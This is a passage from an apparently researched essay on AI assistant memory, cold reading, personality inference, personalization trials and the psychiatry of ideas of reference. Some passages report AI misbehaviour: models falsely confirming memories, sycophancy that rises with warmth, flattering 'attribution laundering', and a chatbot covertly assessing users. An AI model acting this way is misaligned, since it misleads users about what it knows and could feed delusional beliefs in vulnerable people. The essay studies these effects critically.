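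Memory features make the biggest difference to the last step, where the psychic repeats back what the client has said. The psychic has to get the client to forget that she was the source, by changing the subject and returning to the fact later. A memory feature can produce the same delay without anyone arranging it. If a user mentioned her sister in March and the assistant brings the sister up in October, she has had seven months to forget that she mentioned her, and the transcript that would show it is in a conversation she may never reopen.

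### No deceiver, and mostly true facts

An assistant doesn't need any intention to deceive, which separates it from a fraudulent psychic but not from a sincere one, whose clients are just as impressed. Hyman believed in his own palmistry, and Dutton suggested that researchers find out how many cold readers have convinced themselves that they have real powers.

Commenters on Lopez's post disagreed about whether the persona in the transcript had aims of its own. One thought ChatGPT had treated the conversation as role-play and kept adding to a story that the user seemed to enjoy. Lopez accepted much of this but argued that a persona that imitates a character with motives ends up acting as if it had them. The disagreement matters little for explaining why the user felt known, since he would have read the same words either way.

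The accuracy of the facts matters more. An assistant that draws on a stored profile doesn't need to guess that a user has lost someone, because she may have told it. This is closer to hot reading, in which readers have used directories, the contents of a client's coat and purse, and more recently social media. One manual that Roe cites lists eleven pieces of information that a reader can get from a check. Hot readers mix such facts with general statements and seldom recite them outright, which makes the whole reading seem equally well informed. Willison's "horoscope" from ChatGPT mixed a few details about his projects with stock praise in the same way.

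A hot reader secretly gathers facts about a client beforehand, whereas an assistant usually gets them from the user, except when it draws on connected apps. The hot reader's clients are right that they never told the reader these facts, and are wrong only about how the reader learned them. When an assistant's user thinks "I never told it that," the user has usually forgotten doing so.

Hyman writes in his rules that if a reader can persuade a client that he knows one thing about her that he couldn't have learned normally, she will assume that he knows everything and start to confide in him. He offers this as practical advice from experience and cites no experiment. If the same is true of assistants, one remembered fact whose source the user has forgotten could have a greater effect on her than many facts she knows she supplied.

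### How much an answer adds

Specificity measures how few people a statement fits, but it can't distinguish insight from repeating known information. "You live in Leeds" is specific, but it shows no insight if the user has just told the speaker where they live. A second measure, novelty, counts only what the answer adds to what the user supplied.

If *pᵢ* is the share of people whom true statement *i* fits, and the statements are independent, then

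novelty = Σ log₂(1/pᵢ), summed only over the statements the user did not supply.

Specificity is the same sum over all the true statements, so novelty can never exceed it. The table gives some examples in bits. The 1 in 500 share used for the second row and the 1 in 8,000 used for the third are assumptions.

| Statement | Where it came from | Specificity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself. | Stock line | 0.04 | 0.04 |
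| Your brother was in a serious car crash. | The client just said so | 9.0 | 0 |
| You are a vegetarian with two children, and you live in Leeds. | Stored profile | 13.0 | 0 |
| You are more outgoing than most people. | Correct inference from her messages | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A cold reading starts with vague statements. If the reader succeeds in fishing for details, the statements become specific but tell the client nothing new. An assistant with a stored profile can make that kind of statement from the start.

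A user judges novelty by comparing the answer with what she remembers typing, not with the full record. If she has forgotten telling the assistant about her diet, her children and her city, all 13 bits will look like information she never gave it. A reader of a Barnum statement can misjudge how many other people it fits, whereas this user judges that correctly but is mistaken about what she told the assistant. The claim about memory features depends heavily on how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by asking users to mark which statements they think they supplied, then checking those marks against the logs.

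The measure has two problems. Someone must decide whether an obvious implication counts as supplied. For example, a man who asks for gluten-free recipes every week has more or less said that he avoids gluten. The measure also counts only true statements, so anyone who guesses often enough can score well, and a fair score has to include the misses. Roe mentions a medium who gave 72 first names in a single show. If each name had a 5% chance of matching one of a given client's relatives, she would average 3.6 hits per client by luck.

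Assistants can also make it easier for users to make the opposite mistake and overrate themselves rather than the assistant. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor and Claude, 2026), an essay that a human author wrote with Anthropic's model, describes "attribution laundering", in which the model does the thinking and then congratulates the user on the insight. This reverses cold reading, where the psychic takes credit for what the client said. It could feed grandiose ideas in a user who falls for it, but it wouldn't lead her to think that the assistant had special knowledge of her.

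### What a model can infer from someone's words

Besides using stock lines and recalling facts, an assistant built on a language model can infer things about people that they never stated, which psychics claim to do but mostly can't. If it does this well, users who feel known may be right.

Most of the research concerns the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate themselves on a questionnaire, a model scores them from something they wrote or said, and researchers calculate the correlation *r* between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into a success rate. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the model puts a person on the correct side of the midpoint (more outgoing than most, or less) is

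a = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

A coin toss gets 50%.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) comes closest to ordinary use. In the study, 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in a questionnaire. The chatbot had instructions to assess some people's personalities without letting them notice, to get to know others, and just to be a helpful assistant to the rest. Afterward, GPT-4 scored each person's personality from the transcript.

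In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz used the latest 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 people. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) gives the resulting correlations as 0.29 to 0.33 and cites another study of written text that found roughly 0.25 to 0.40. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used 518 interviews averaging almost 3,000 words.

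| Material | How the model scored it | Correlation | Correct side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a helpful assistant | GPT-4, no special training | 0.117 (average) | 54% |
| Chat with a bot getting to know the user | GPT-4, no special training | 0.218 (average) | 57% |
| Chat with a bot secretly assessing the user | GPT-4, no special training | 0.443 (average) | 65% |
| 200 Facebook posts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, no special training | 0.29–0.33 | 59–61% |
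| Interview | GPT-5 mini, no special training | 0.158 (best result) | 55% |
| Interview | GPT-4.1 mini, trained on other interviews | 0.718 (best trait) | 75% |

The chatbot that fished for information, as a psychic does in a cold reading, learned far more than the one that only helped. People found it just as pleasant and natural to talk to as the one that was getting to know them. The helpful assistant, which most resembles the products people use, did barely better than chance. But 15 messages is a short conversation. Peters and colleagues expect longer or repeated conversations to improve accuracy, and a product with two years of chats could plausibly do much better than any figure in the first three rows.

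In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's spoken streams of thought or daily video diaries, without training the models for the task. The models' agreement with people's self-ratings matched or exceeded several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the seven models worked best. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study covered more than 160 people and that the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do. It also says the study did not test the models against friends or family, so that comparison must rest on figures from other research.

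This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero results for GPT-5 mini. Three other models also did poorly when Zhu's team tested them earlier on the same collection of interviews, in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025). The questionnaire may be part of the reason, because it had only two questions per trait, ten in all, and so gave rough self-ratings. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on the other interviews reached 0.718 for conscientiousness with the same questionnaire. But that model may have benefited from the sample, which came from five groups, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis. If these groups differ in personality, a trained model could do fairly well just by recognizing a speaker's group. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language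 Models* also found that models without special training did worst and specially trained ones did best, but that every method had some validity.

So the objection is sound, but the amount of insight is small by the standard of recalled facts. When a model correctly tells someone that she is more outgoing than most, the statement is worth one bit. Averaged over right and wrong answers, such a statement adds

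1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a) bits,

which comes to about 0.07 bits at 65% accuracy and 0.2 bits at 75%. Recalling that she is a vegetarian is worth 4.3 bits of specificity. A user who feels that an assistant knows her is therefore likely to be responding much more to what it has stored than to what it has worked out, unless its inferences about her are far better than these.

### When feeling known is justified

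A user has good reason to feel known when an assistant tells her something that is true of her but false of many other people, she hadn't already told it, and it gets such things right more often than it would by guessing. Palmistry clients have been satisfied with their readings for a century, which suggests that being struck by a remark is not enough. Hyman later wrote that some leading academic psychologists resembled those clients because they trusted tests that nobody had shown to work.

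A model that meets this standard may still tell her nothing new about herself. Most of these studies count a model as correct when it agrees with the person's own ratings, so a perfect score would mean telling people what they already think. Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes. Roe cites a later paper in which Hyman wrote that a psychic's reading seldom gives clients new information but can still help them see a problem differently. An assistant can plausibly do the same with facts she supplied.

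An assistant that remembers still has access only to a user's words, her connected data and what the model learned in training. An accurate inference suggests that it reads people well, not that it has a hidden source. Its claims differ in practice from a cold reading when it can point to its evidence. If an assistant tells a woman that she worries more than most people and cites eleven chats in which she asked whether a colleague was angry with her, she can reread them and decide for herself. If it can say only that it senses a weight she has carried since childhood, she has no more evidence to check than she would after a tea-leaf reading.

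## What personalization changes in how people regard an assistant

The best evidence on whether an assistant's memory makes users feel known, with or without good reason, comes from experiments that turn memory on for some people and off for others. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, released one such experiment in September 2026, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

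### Noticing memory without feeling closer

Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their work, health, diet, hobbies, values and recent life events, which the researchers presented as an eligibility check. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three chatbots:

- The control chatbot started afresh each day.
- The memory chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier sessions.
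- The survey chatbot received a summary of the questionnaire from the first day on.

The two personalized chatbots were told to use personal facts subtly and never to say that they had a summary. For someone who liked quiet places, the chatbot might call the library "a good, quiet spot to study" without mentioning her tastes. This resembles the basil answer that fitted a woman's marriage without explaining why. On average, people rated the personalized chatbots no creepier than the control, though they could easily have found such details uncanny.

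Participants did notice the personalization. After the last session, they rated four statements, including that the assistant seemed to have information about their preferences and that it seemed to know them well. On a seven-point scale, the combined score was 0.80 points higher with memory than without (*d* = 0.67) and 0.94 points higher with the survey (*d* = 0.79). The effect size *d* is the difference divided by a measure of how much scores vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Because the combined score mixes the accurate observation that the assistant had information with the feeling of being known, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the feeling.

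To measure closeness, participants chose which of seven pictures of two circles, one for the person and one for the AI, had the overlap that best described their relationship. The average was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The effect size for memory against control was d = 0.03. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to +0.28 points for the difference between those two means, so a large average effect of memory is very unlikely.

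Closeness grew in all three groups, by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 over the five days. Someone who watched only the group whose chatbot had memory might well have credited the memory for this growth. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over time, whether or not it remembered them.

An earlier, longer British trial found much the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot received summaries of past conversations for 999 of them and no summaries for the other 997. When asked whether it seemed to remember those conversations, the first group gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, and the second gave 33.0. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging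 or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health at the end of the trial.

Two teams using different chatbots have found that ordinary people notice an assistant's memory but don't become much more attached to the assistant. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that most users warm to an assistant because it remembers them.

### More like a friend, and slightly more conscious

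Memory did change two things in the British trial. Each week, people rated their AI on a scale from 0 (more like a tool) to 100 (more like a friend). Memory moved the average rating 2.98 points toward "friend", though the average user still saw the AI as more of a tool. At the end, people also rated how conscious AI assistants seemed, and memory raised the average rating by 4.53 points.

The second result fits the story of James, who took ChatGPT's unexpected recall as evidence of a mind. It may also matter for referential beliefs, because a person who finds a hidden message in a text will usually suppose that someone put it there. But thinking an AI seems slightly more conscious is very different from thinking it is sending signals. Kirk and colleagues also asked whether AI really is conscious, and they report that this belief increased only with the chatbot's manner, not with its memory.

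The trial mainly studied the assistant's manner. The researchers varied it with a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to or subtract from the model's internal calculations to make it behave more or less like someone seeking a relationship. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. The table shows the effects of memory and of warmth on 0–100 scales.

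| Rating | Memory against none | Warm against cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | no detectable effect | +7.40 |
| Likeable | no detectable effect | +5.44 |
| Helpful | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious | +4.53 | +11.01 |

Warmth also raised a combined score for feeling connected and understood by 10.34 points. Even without memory, warm chatbots seemed 13.2 points more personalized than cold ones, much as pleasant predictions seemed more personalized than unpleasant ones in Lee and colleagues' study. A user who says "it really knows me" may therefore be describing the assistant's tone.

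In separate tests without human participants, the model's sycophancy rate also rose with warmth, from 36.9% at a very cold setting to 88.6% at a very warm one. This makes users' recollections of ChatGPT in spring 2025, when both its memory and its manner changed, even harder to interpret.

The feeling of being understood also fell, by 1.70 points a week across the whole British trial and faster with the warm chatbots. The DeepMind team measured closeness differently, but its study lasted only five days and may have captured an early rise that later levels off or reverses.

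### Confiding in it and following its advice

Memory may affect what people tell an assistant more than how they feel about it. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that people disclosed in their messages. The count rose over the sessions in every group, slightly faster with memory (d = 0.08). Averaged over the week, it was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Participants whose assistant had memory did not report deeper or more intimate conversations, so if they disclosed more, they may not have noticed.

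A small increase could still build up, because every disclosure gives a memory feature more to store and use. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, found signs of such a loop in 24 students who talked with a voice assistant for about five minutes in each of ten daily sessions. When students rated its memory higher in one session, they tended to be more comfortable confiding in it in the next. But the memory rating depended on how familiar and enjoyable the assistant had seemed earlier, so it was partly a judgment about the relationship. All 24 students had an assistant with memory, so there was no comparison group. The rating also averaged "remembers past conversations" with "understands me", so the study can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of feeling understood.

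To see whether personalization made people too trusting, the DeepMind team asked participants for up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offered a bonus for each one that would work. An AI assistant suggested twenty uses, half of them possible (such as resetting a router) and half impossible (such as extending a Wi-Fi signal). Neither form of personalization led people to accept more of the impossible ones. People whose assistant had memory accepted about half a suggestion more from the possible ones (d = 0.17), which does not suggest poor judgment. This result and the disclosure counts were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered them in advance as tests. With so many outcomes, chance alone would probably produce a few such differences.

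After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points out of seven with memory and 0.39 with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may feel presumptuous when it comes from a model that seems to know someone before they have built any rapport. This can't explain the result for memory, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. But it had the same instructions about personalizing as the survey chatbot, which the researchers mention in a footnote as a possible cause. Since the two differences were almost the same size, the instructions may account for most of both, rather than anything the chatbots knew about people.

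By the end, people with either personalized chatbot were also slightly less likely than the control group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. This is the opposite of what one would expect if memory made an assistant seem wiser.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested the authority of a personalized answer more directly. They told 407 British adults about an invented city, Harborview, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It used the same arguments with everyone, but in half of the conversations it explained them "based on your background in" the person's work, studies or hobbies, with matching analogies, which the researchers call contextualization. In half of the conversations, the assistant was also warm, praising the user's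 questions and using some emojis.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Contextualization alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. With both, it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. In all four groups, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, and neither contextualization nor warmth detectably changed their trust in the assistant.

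Yazan and colleagues suggest that obvious tailoring and praise may have looked like attempts to persuade. The contextualized answers were also about 21 words longer, and the separate effects of contextualization and warmth lost significance when the researchers controlled for length and readability. Either way, personal details gave the assistant no extra authority in this study. But participants had just typed in their backgrounds, and those with a contextualized assistant knew it would use them. The claim about memory concerns users who have forgotten where a detail came from.

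### People who already confide in an assistant

The people in these experiments talked with a chatbot because researchers paid them to. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) instead studied 24 adults who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and most shared some of their chats.

All 24 participants valued answers that fitted their situation. Many said they trusted the AI because they had shaped it by correcting its replies, rewriting their instructions or asking it to remember something. One liked it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond." Their position is nearly the reverse of that of a psychic's client, who doesn't realize how much of the reading she supplied herself. Most participants also said they steered the conversation and judged the answers for themselves.

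Eleven people described habitual use or growing closeness, sometimes alongside clear doubts. Syrl (a pseudonym) said the AI was perhaps a best friend, but also that it did not understand what she was trying to say. In one chat, Syrl wondered whether it remembered an earlier conversation about self-fulfilling prophecies. It replied, "LOL, of course I remember!" and added a general remark about how such prophecies keep people stuck. The exchange doesn't show whether the earlier conversation was in the model's input. The OP-Bench tests found that models often confirm memories that don't exist, so the reply is poor evidence of recall, though a user could easily conclude that the AI remembered.

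Volpato and colleagues warn that customizing an assistant may produce a familiarity that feels like trust but isn't a good reason to trust the assistant. Some participants also thought the AI was objective because it wasn't human, which could make its agreement seem like independent confirmation.

These accounts show that heavy emotional use can go along with a fairly realistic view of the machine, but not how often it does. The study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, which probably removed many of the people at greatest risk of psychosis. The researchers also reported only themes that applied to at least a quarter of the 24 participants, so one person's belief that the AI was sending coded messages would not have qualified.

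### What an average can hide

None of these studies reported a measure of referential thinking, so they provide no direct evidence on the last step of the claim. They examined some of the feelings that might lead to such thinking, in people who were mostly not at high risk, and over a month at most.

The conditions were also gentler than ordinary life can be. In the DeepMind trial, people discussed a set topic and then stopped, whereas a troubled user can carry on all night. During a pilot, the researchers saw the chatbot escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they told it not to. They write that they changed the instructions for every group, but the control instructions printed in their paper don't include the change. If only the personalized chatbots had it, their calmer tone could have hidden part of the effect of memory. The British trial gave people a button for reporting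 harm, which they pressed only for technical problems. That is mildly reassuring about acute distress, but someone delighted by what they took to be a private message in a reply would have had no reason to press it.

Even in a perfect trial, an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose memory raised scores on a 100-point scale of referential thinking by 50 points in one user in a thousand and had no effect on the others. The average would rise by 0.05 points. In the British trial, the margin of error for memory's effect on the friend-or-tool scale was about 2.5 points either way, fifty times that rise.

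A small effect on everyone could matter too. Suppose proneness to referential beliefs follows a bell curve and only the top one in a thousand people become deluded. Shifting everyone up by 0.3 standard deviations would raise that to about 2.6 in a thousand. The DeepMind team designed its trial to detect differences of d = 0.3 or more, but ended up with fewer people than planned.

Kirk and colleagues found a case where an average hid a pattern among some users, though it concerned chatbots' warmth, not their memory. Warm chatbots had no detectable effect on average wellbeing. But 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less over the month while feeling sadder when the week's conversations ended. This pattern was more common with warm chatbots, with about one additional person showing it for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern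 a signal of dependency, which is a strong term for two diverging trends in questionnaire answers.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the overall results over 21 days masked differences between users. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends. But participants were not assigned to see it that way, so those who did may have differed from the others from the start.

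How large would a trial have to be to catch harm in one user in a thousand? Let *p₀* be the share of people who develop a referential delusion without memory, and *p₁* the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. Each row of the table adds one affected user per thousand to a different starting rate. The formula is unreliable when one rate is zero, so the first row comes from an exact test instead.

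| Without memory | With memory | People per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7,900 | 15,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 | 163,000 | 326,000 |
| 600 in 1,000 | 601 in 1,000 | 3.8 million | 7.5 million |

The required size depends heavily on how common the outcome already is. The last row roughly matches mild ideas of reference, which about 60% of people in one non-clinical sample had experienced. Asking users whether they have ever had one would not work, so a trial would need to count something rarer and more serious. These figures also assume that nobody drops out, but about 10% of the people who began the DeepMind trial left within five days.

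With 1,000 people per group, as in the British trial, researchers could reliably detect a delusion that memory caused in about eight users in a thousand, provided it never occurred without memory. With roughly 330 per group, as in the DeepMind trial, the rate would have to be about 24 in a thousand. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So even if a trial found no delusions among 999 memory users, the true rate could still be 3 in a thousand, or 300,000 people in a product with 100 million users.

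This arithmetic shows that the trials could have missed a rare harm, but it gives no reason to think the harm exists. The trials could equally have missed a rare benefit, such as memory curing delusions in one user in a thousand. The results do make it unlikely that memory feeds referential beliefs by making most people feel much closer to the assistant. To feed such beliefs, memory would have to affect a minority far more than everyone else, or work in a way that these trials didn't measure.

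A trial could be much smaller if researchers knew who was at risk. If only one user in 50 is vulnerable, and memory causes delusions in 5% of that group, the overall rate is one user in a thousand. But a trial that recruited only vulnerable users would need about 160 people with memory and 160 without. It would be hard to justify giving these people a feature that might harm them, so researchers could instead recruit people who already use memory and turn it off for a random half.

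The companies that run assistants could also carry out the larger trials. If OpenAI had randomly chosen the first users of its April 2025 memory upgrade, and had asked them and the people still waiting a few questions about referential beliefs, it could have run a trial of 47,000 people with little extra recruitment.

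## How ideas of reference arise

Even a trial with 47,000 users would need a way to identify the few who had begun to see personal messages in ordinary text. Psychiatrists have questionnaires and interviews for this, and several theories about who is prone to such ideas and why. Hardly any of this work involves AI, but it helps clarify what a memory feature would have to change in a person to encourage these ideas.

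### From self-consciousness to delusion

Most people have walked past a laughing group and wondered whether the joke was about them. *Developing and validating the Japanese version of the Referential Thinking Scale* cites a study in which almost all the university students had wrongly believed that someone else's actions were aimed at them. Freeman and colleagues place such thoughts low in a hierarchy of suspicion, alongside social anxiety. At the top are beliefs that other people mean serious harm, which are rarer and more distressing. But ideas of reference are also a symptom that more than half of people with schizophrenia have, and they can be an early sign of psychosis or of a relapse.

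The Referential Thinking Scale, by Lenzenweger and colleagues, has 34 true-or-false statements on five themes: laughter and comments, attention to one's appearance, guilt and shame, messages in songs, newspapers and books, and other people's reactions. Researchers mix in unrelated statements to hide the scale's purpose. In the Japanese study of 300 people in their twenties, most had a few ideas of reference and a small number had many. Participants agreed with 4.4 statements on average, and individual scores ranged from 0 to 29.

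A count of statements doesn't show how firmly anyone believes them. For that, a clinician can use the Ideas of Reference Interview Scale. García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025), in *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, describe its four ratings:

- *Pervasiveness*: how far the ideas are present in the person's daily life.
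- *Discrepancy*: how likely the person thinks it is that the event was aimed specifically at him or her.
- *Conviction*: how firmly the person holds to that interpretation.
- *Frequency*: how often it happened in the past month.

Two users might both think ChatGPT has hinted at their divorce. One had the thought once, while tired, and half dismissed it, but the other has it every evening and can't be talked out of it. They would get the same score on a true-or-false question but different scores in the interview. Since an assistant's replies are aimed at the user, the discrepancy rating would have to apply to the belief that there was a hint, not to the belief that the reply was meant for them.

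### Being watched and being sent messages

Both instruments cover the feeling that others are looking, laughing or gossiping, and the rather different feeling that a song, a headline or a double meaning in someone's speech carries a special message.

*The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people* counted the two beliefs separately in 200 patients with schizophrenia. About 64% believed that others were talking about them, 53% believed that television, radio, print or similar sources were sending them special messages, and 27% reported both beliefs. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 33% should have had both (0.635 × 0.525), so patients with one were somewhat less likely to have the other. This may partly be because people with neither belief are less likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia and therefore to be in the sample. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with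 the view that the two beliefs are a single symptom.

An assistant produces text and can't stare or whisper, so a referential belief about one of its answers would be much closer to finding a personal message in a newspaper than to suspecting bus passengers of gossip. Memory complicates this a little, because a user who learns that ChatGPT keeps a summary of her may also start to feel, in a sense correctly, that she is being watched.

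The Referential Thinking Scale is weakest at measuring this kind of belief. In the version that best fitted the Japanese data, only 4 of the 34 statements concern songs, newspapers and books, and answers to them agree poorly with one another, with an internal consistency of 0.41, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for the whole scale. Scores on these four were also the least stable over four weeks. A memory feature that affected only these statements could raise someone's total by four points at most, which is less than the standard deviation of 5. An experiment using the scale could easily miss such an effect, because most of the statements are about laughter and staring.

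The messages people perceive can also be pleasant. *Psychotic-like experiences among university female students in Qatar* describes six students who had occasionally felt that something, usually on social media, carried a special message for them. Three took the messages as comfort from God in a difficult time, and one blamed Satan and jinn. Few people would worry about a student who finds comfort in an Instagram post, but researchers who ask only about threatening messages would miss such experiences. A flattering assistant seems more likely to inspire comforting experiences than threatening ones.

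*Can delusions be understood linguistically?* tentatively suggests that a patient with referential delusions either perceives a reference where there is none or thinks that words about somebody else refer to him. Neither description fits an assistant's reply well, since the reply really is addressed to the user. Reading a hidden meaning into it is a subtler mistake, and probably harder for a friend to correct.

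### Who is prone to them

Public self-consciousness, the habit of thinking about how one looks to other people, may contribute to ideas of reference. So may schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Its "positive" traits include magical thinking and unusual perceptions, and its "negative" traits include social withdrawal.

The Japanese team tested both. The 300 participants filled in the Referential Thinking Scale and a 12-item questionnaire about more suspicious ideas, such as the worry that friends talking in private are being unkind. The table shows how many standard deviations each score changed when a trait rose by one standard deviation and the other measures stayed the same.

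| Trait | Referential Thinking Scale | Suspicious ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Public self-consciousness | not significant | +0.46 |
| Positive schizotypy | +0.48 | not significant |
| Disorganized speech and behavior | +0.27 | not significant |
| Negative schizotypy | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Fear of being observed | +0.12 | +0.20 |

If this is right, a user who worries about what people think of her is not especially likely to find messages in a chatbot's answers, but one given to magical thinking may be. This difference comes partly from the questionnaires, though. Of the 33 items that measure positive schizotypy, 9 are about ideas of reference, so the researchers were partly predicting ideas of reference from ideas of reference. Other teams have found that scores on the Referential Thinking Scale do rise with public self-consciousness, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.34 in healthy people and patients.

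Self-reports also depend on honesty and insight, so *Vulnerability to Psychosis, Ideas of Reference and Evaluation with an Implicit Test* (Bendala-Rodríguez, Senín-Calderón and colleagues, 2019) used a less direct method. In the study, 160 psychology students in Uruguay counted sentences, or the words in them, as fast as they could. Some sentences were neutral and others described referential situations. The 48 students with the most, and most distressing, psychotic-like experiences took about one standard deviation longer on the referential sentences than the other 112. An earlier study using single words found no such difference between patients and students.

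In the version of the test with repeated sentences, the students' stress levels accounted for the whole relationship, so they may have been slower because they were under strain. The result therefore doesn't show that sentences about oneself hold vulnerable people's attention more. Such an effect could matter for AI assistants because their answers are full of "you".

### Why a neutral event might feel important

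The best-known theory concerns dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal, among other things, that something matters. Heinz and Kapur proposed in the early 2000s that in schizophrenia the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, making neutral things seem important, an effect called aberrant salience. A person in this state looks for an explanation and may conclude that these things were meant for them.

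On this theory, the words themselves may hardly matter. A reader could find the phrase "sudden change at home" momentous in advice about a basil plant, whether or not anything had changed at her own home. A stored fact would then affect which phrase she settled on and how she interpreted it, but it would not have caused the feeling.

In *Aberrant Salience and Disorganized Symptoms as Mediators of Psychosis*, Ceballos-Munuera, Senín-Calderón and colleagues (2022) gave 116 students and 214 patients the Referential Thinking Scale and a questionnaire about aberrant salience. The two scores correlated at 0.56. People with more ideas of reference also had more psychotic symptoms, and aberrant salience and disorganized symptoms mediated about 69% of that association. How preoccupied people were with their ideas of reference did not explain any more of it.

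These results fit the theory only loosely. The researchers' model puts ideas of reference before aberrant salience, whereas Kapur's account suggests the reverse. Because the researchers measured everything at around the same time, their data can't show which comes first.

García-León and colleagues tested the theory more directly with brain scans. Dopamine neurons respond to reward prediction errors, the gap between the reward a person expected and the one that arrived. A simple learning rule describes how the gap changes expectations:

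error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + α × error

Here α is the learning rate. With α at 0.4, someone who expects nothing and wins a coin (worth 1) has an error of 1 and now expects 0.4. If she wins again, the error is 0.6, and her expectation rises to 0.64. Her errors shrink as she learns. But if dopamine signaled errors at random, learning would not remove them, and her beliefs about the world could become less accurate as she kept revising them.

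In the scanner, 78 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 43 healthy people chose repeatedly between two images to win ten-cent coins. In half the pairs, one image paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The two groups' brain responses to prediction errors were almost the same, apart from two small areas at the back of the brain that the theory does not involve. The groups did not differ in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward.

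Patients with more severe delusions or more pervasive ideas of reference had weaker responses to prediction errors in several brain regions. Under the theory, their responses should have been stronger. García-León and colleagues mention that the theory could still hold if random bursts of dopamine masked the response to real rewards, or if the scanner, which measures changes over seconds, missed signals that last milliseconds. All the patients were also taking antipsychotic drugs. Even so, aberrant salience seems better supported as a description of how early psychosis feels than as a mechanism in the brain.

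Some people may also need less evidence than others to make up their minds. Suppose a jar contains either 85 red beads and 15 blue ones or the reverse, and someone draws a red bead. The chance that the jar is mostly red is then 85%. If they put it back and draw another red bead, the chance rises to 97%. A person who is certain after one bead is jumping to conclusions, and the same habit could lead someone to take one eerie sentence from an assistant as proof. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) treat this bias as documented in psychosis and cite two meta-analyses. García-León and colleagues are more doubtful, writing that the findings "have not been fully supportive" and citing a review by one of their own team. The theory concerns delusions in general and doesn't explain why some of them take the form of personal messages.

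### From the air loom to the recommendation feed

People have worked new machines into their delusions for at least two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* starts with the case of James Tilly Matthews, published in 1810. Matthews believed that a machine called an air loom controlled him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and sensations on "influencing machines" built from the most advanced technology of the time.

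Hospital records show that the content of delusions changed as new media appeared. In a sample of 120 Slovenian patients from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. Records from an American hospital between 1913 and 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. Doctors reported an early internet delusion in 1997.

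Some patients had delusions about the internet without ever having used a computer. Similarly, some people will come to believe that ChatGPT is sending them signals without having opened it, which complicates any count of cases linked to chatbots. Their number would be a useful baseline. If AI-themed delusions were as common among people who never used an assistant as among similar people who did, using an assistant would not explain the delusions.

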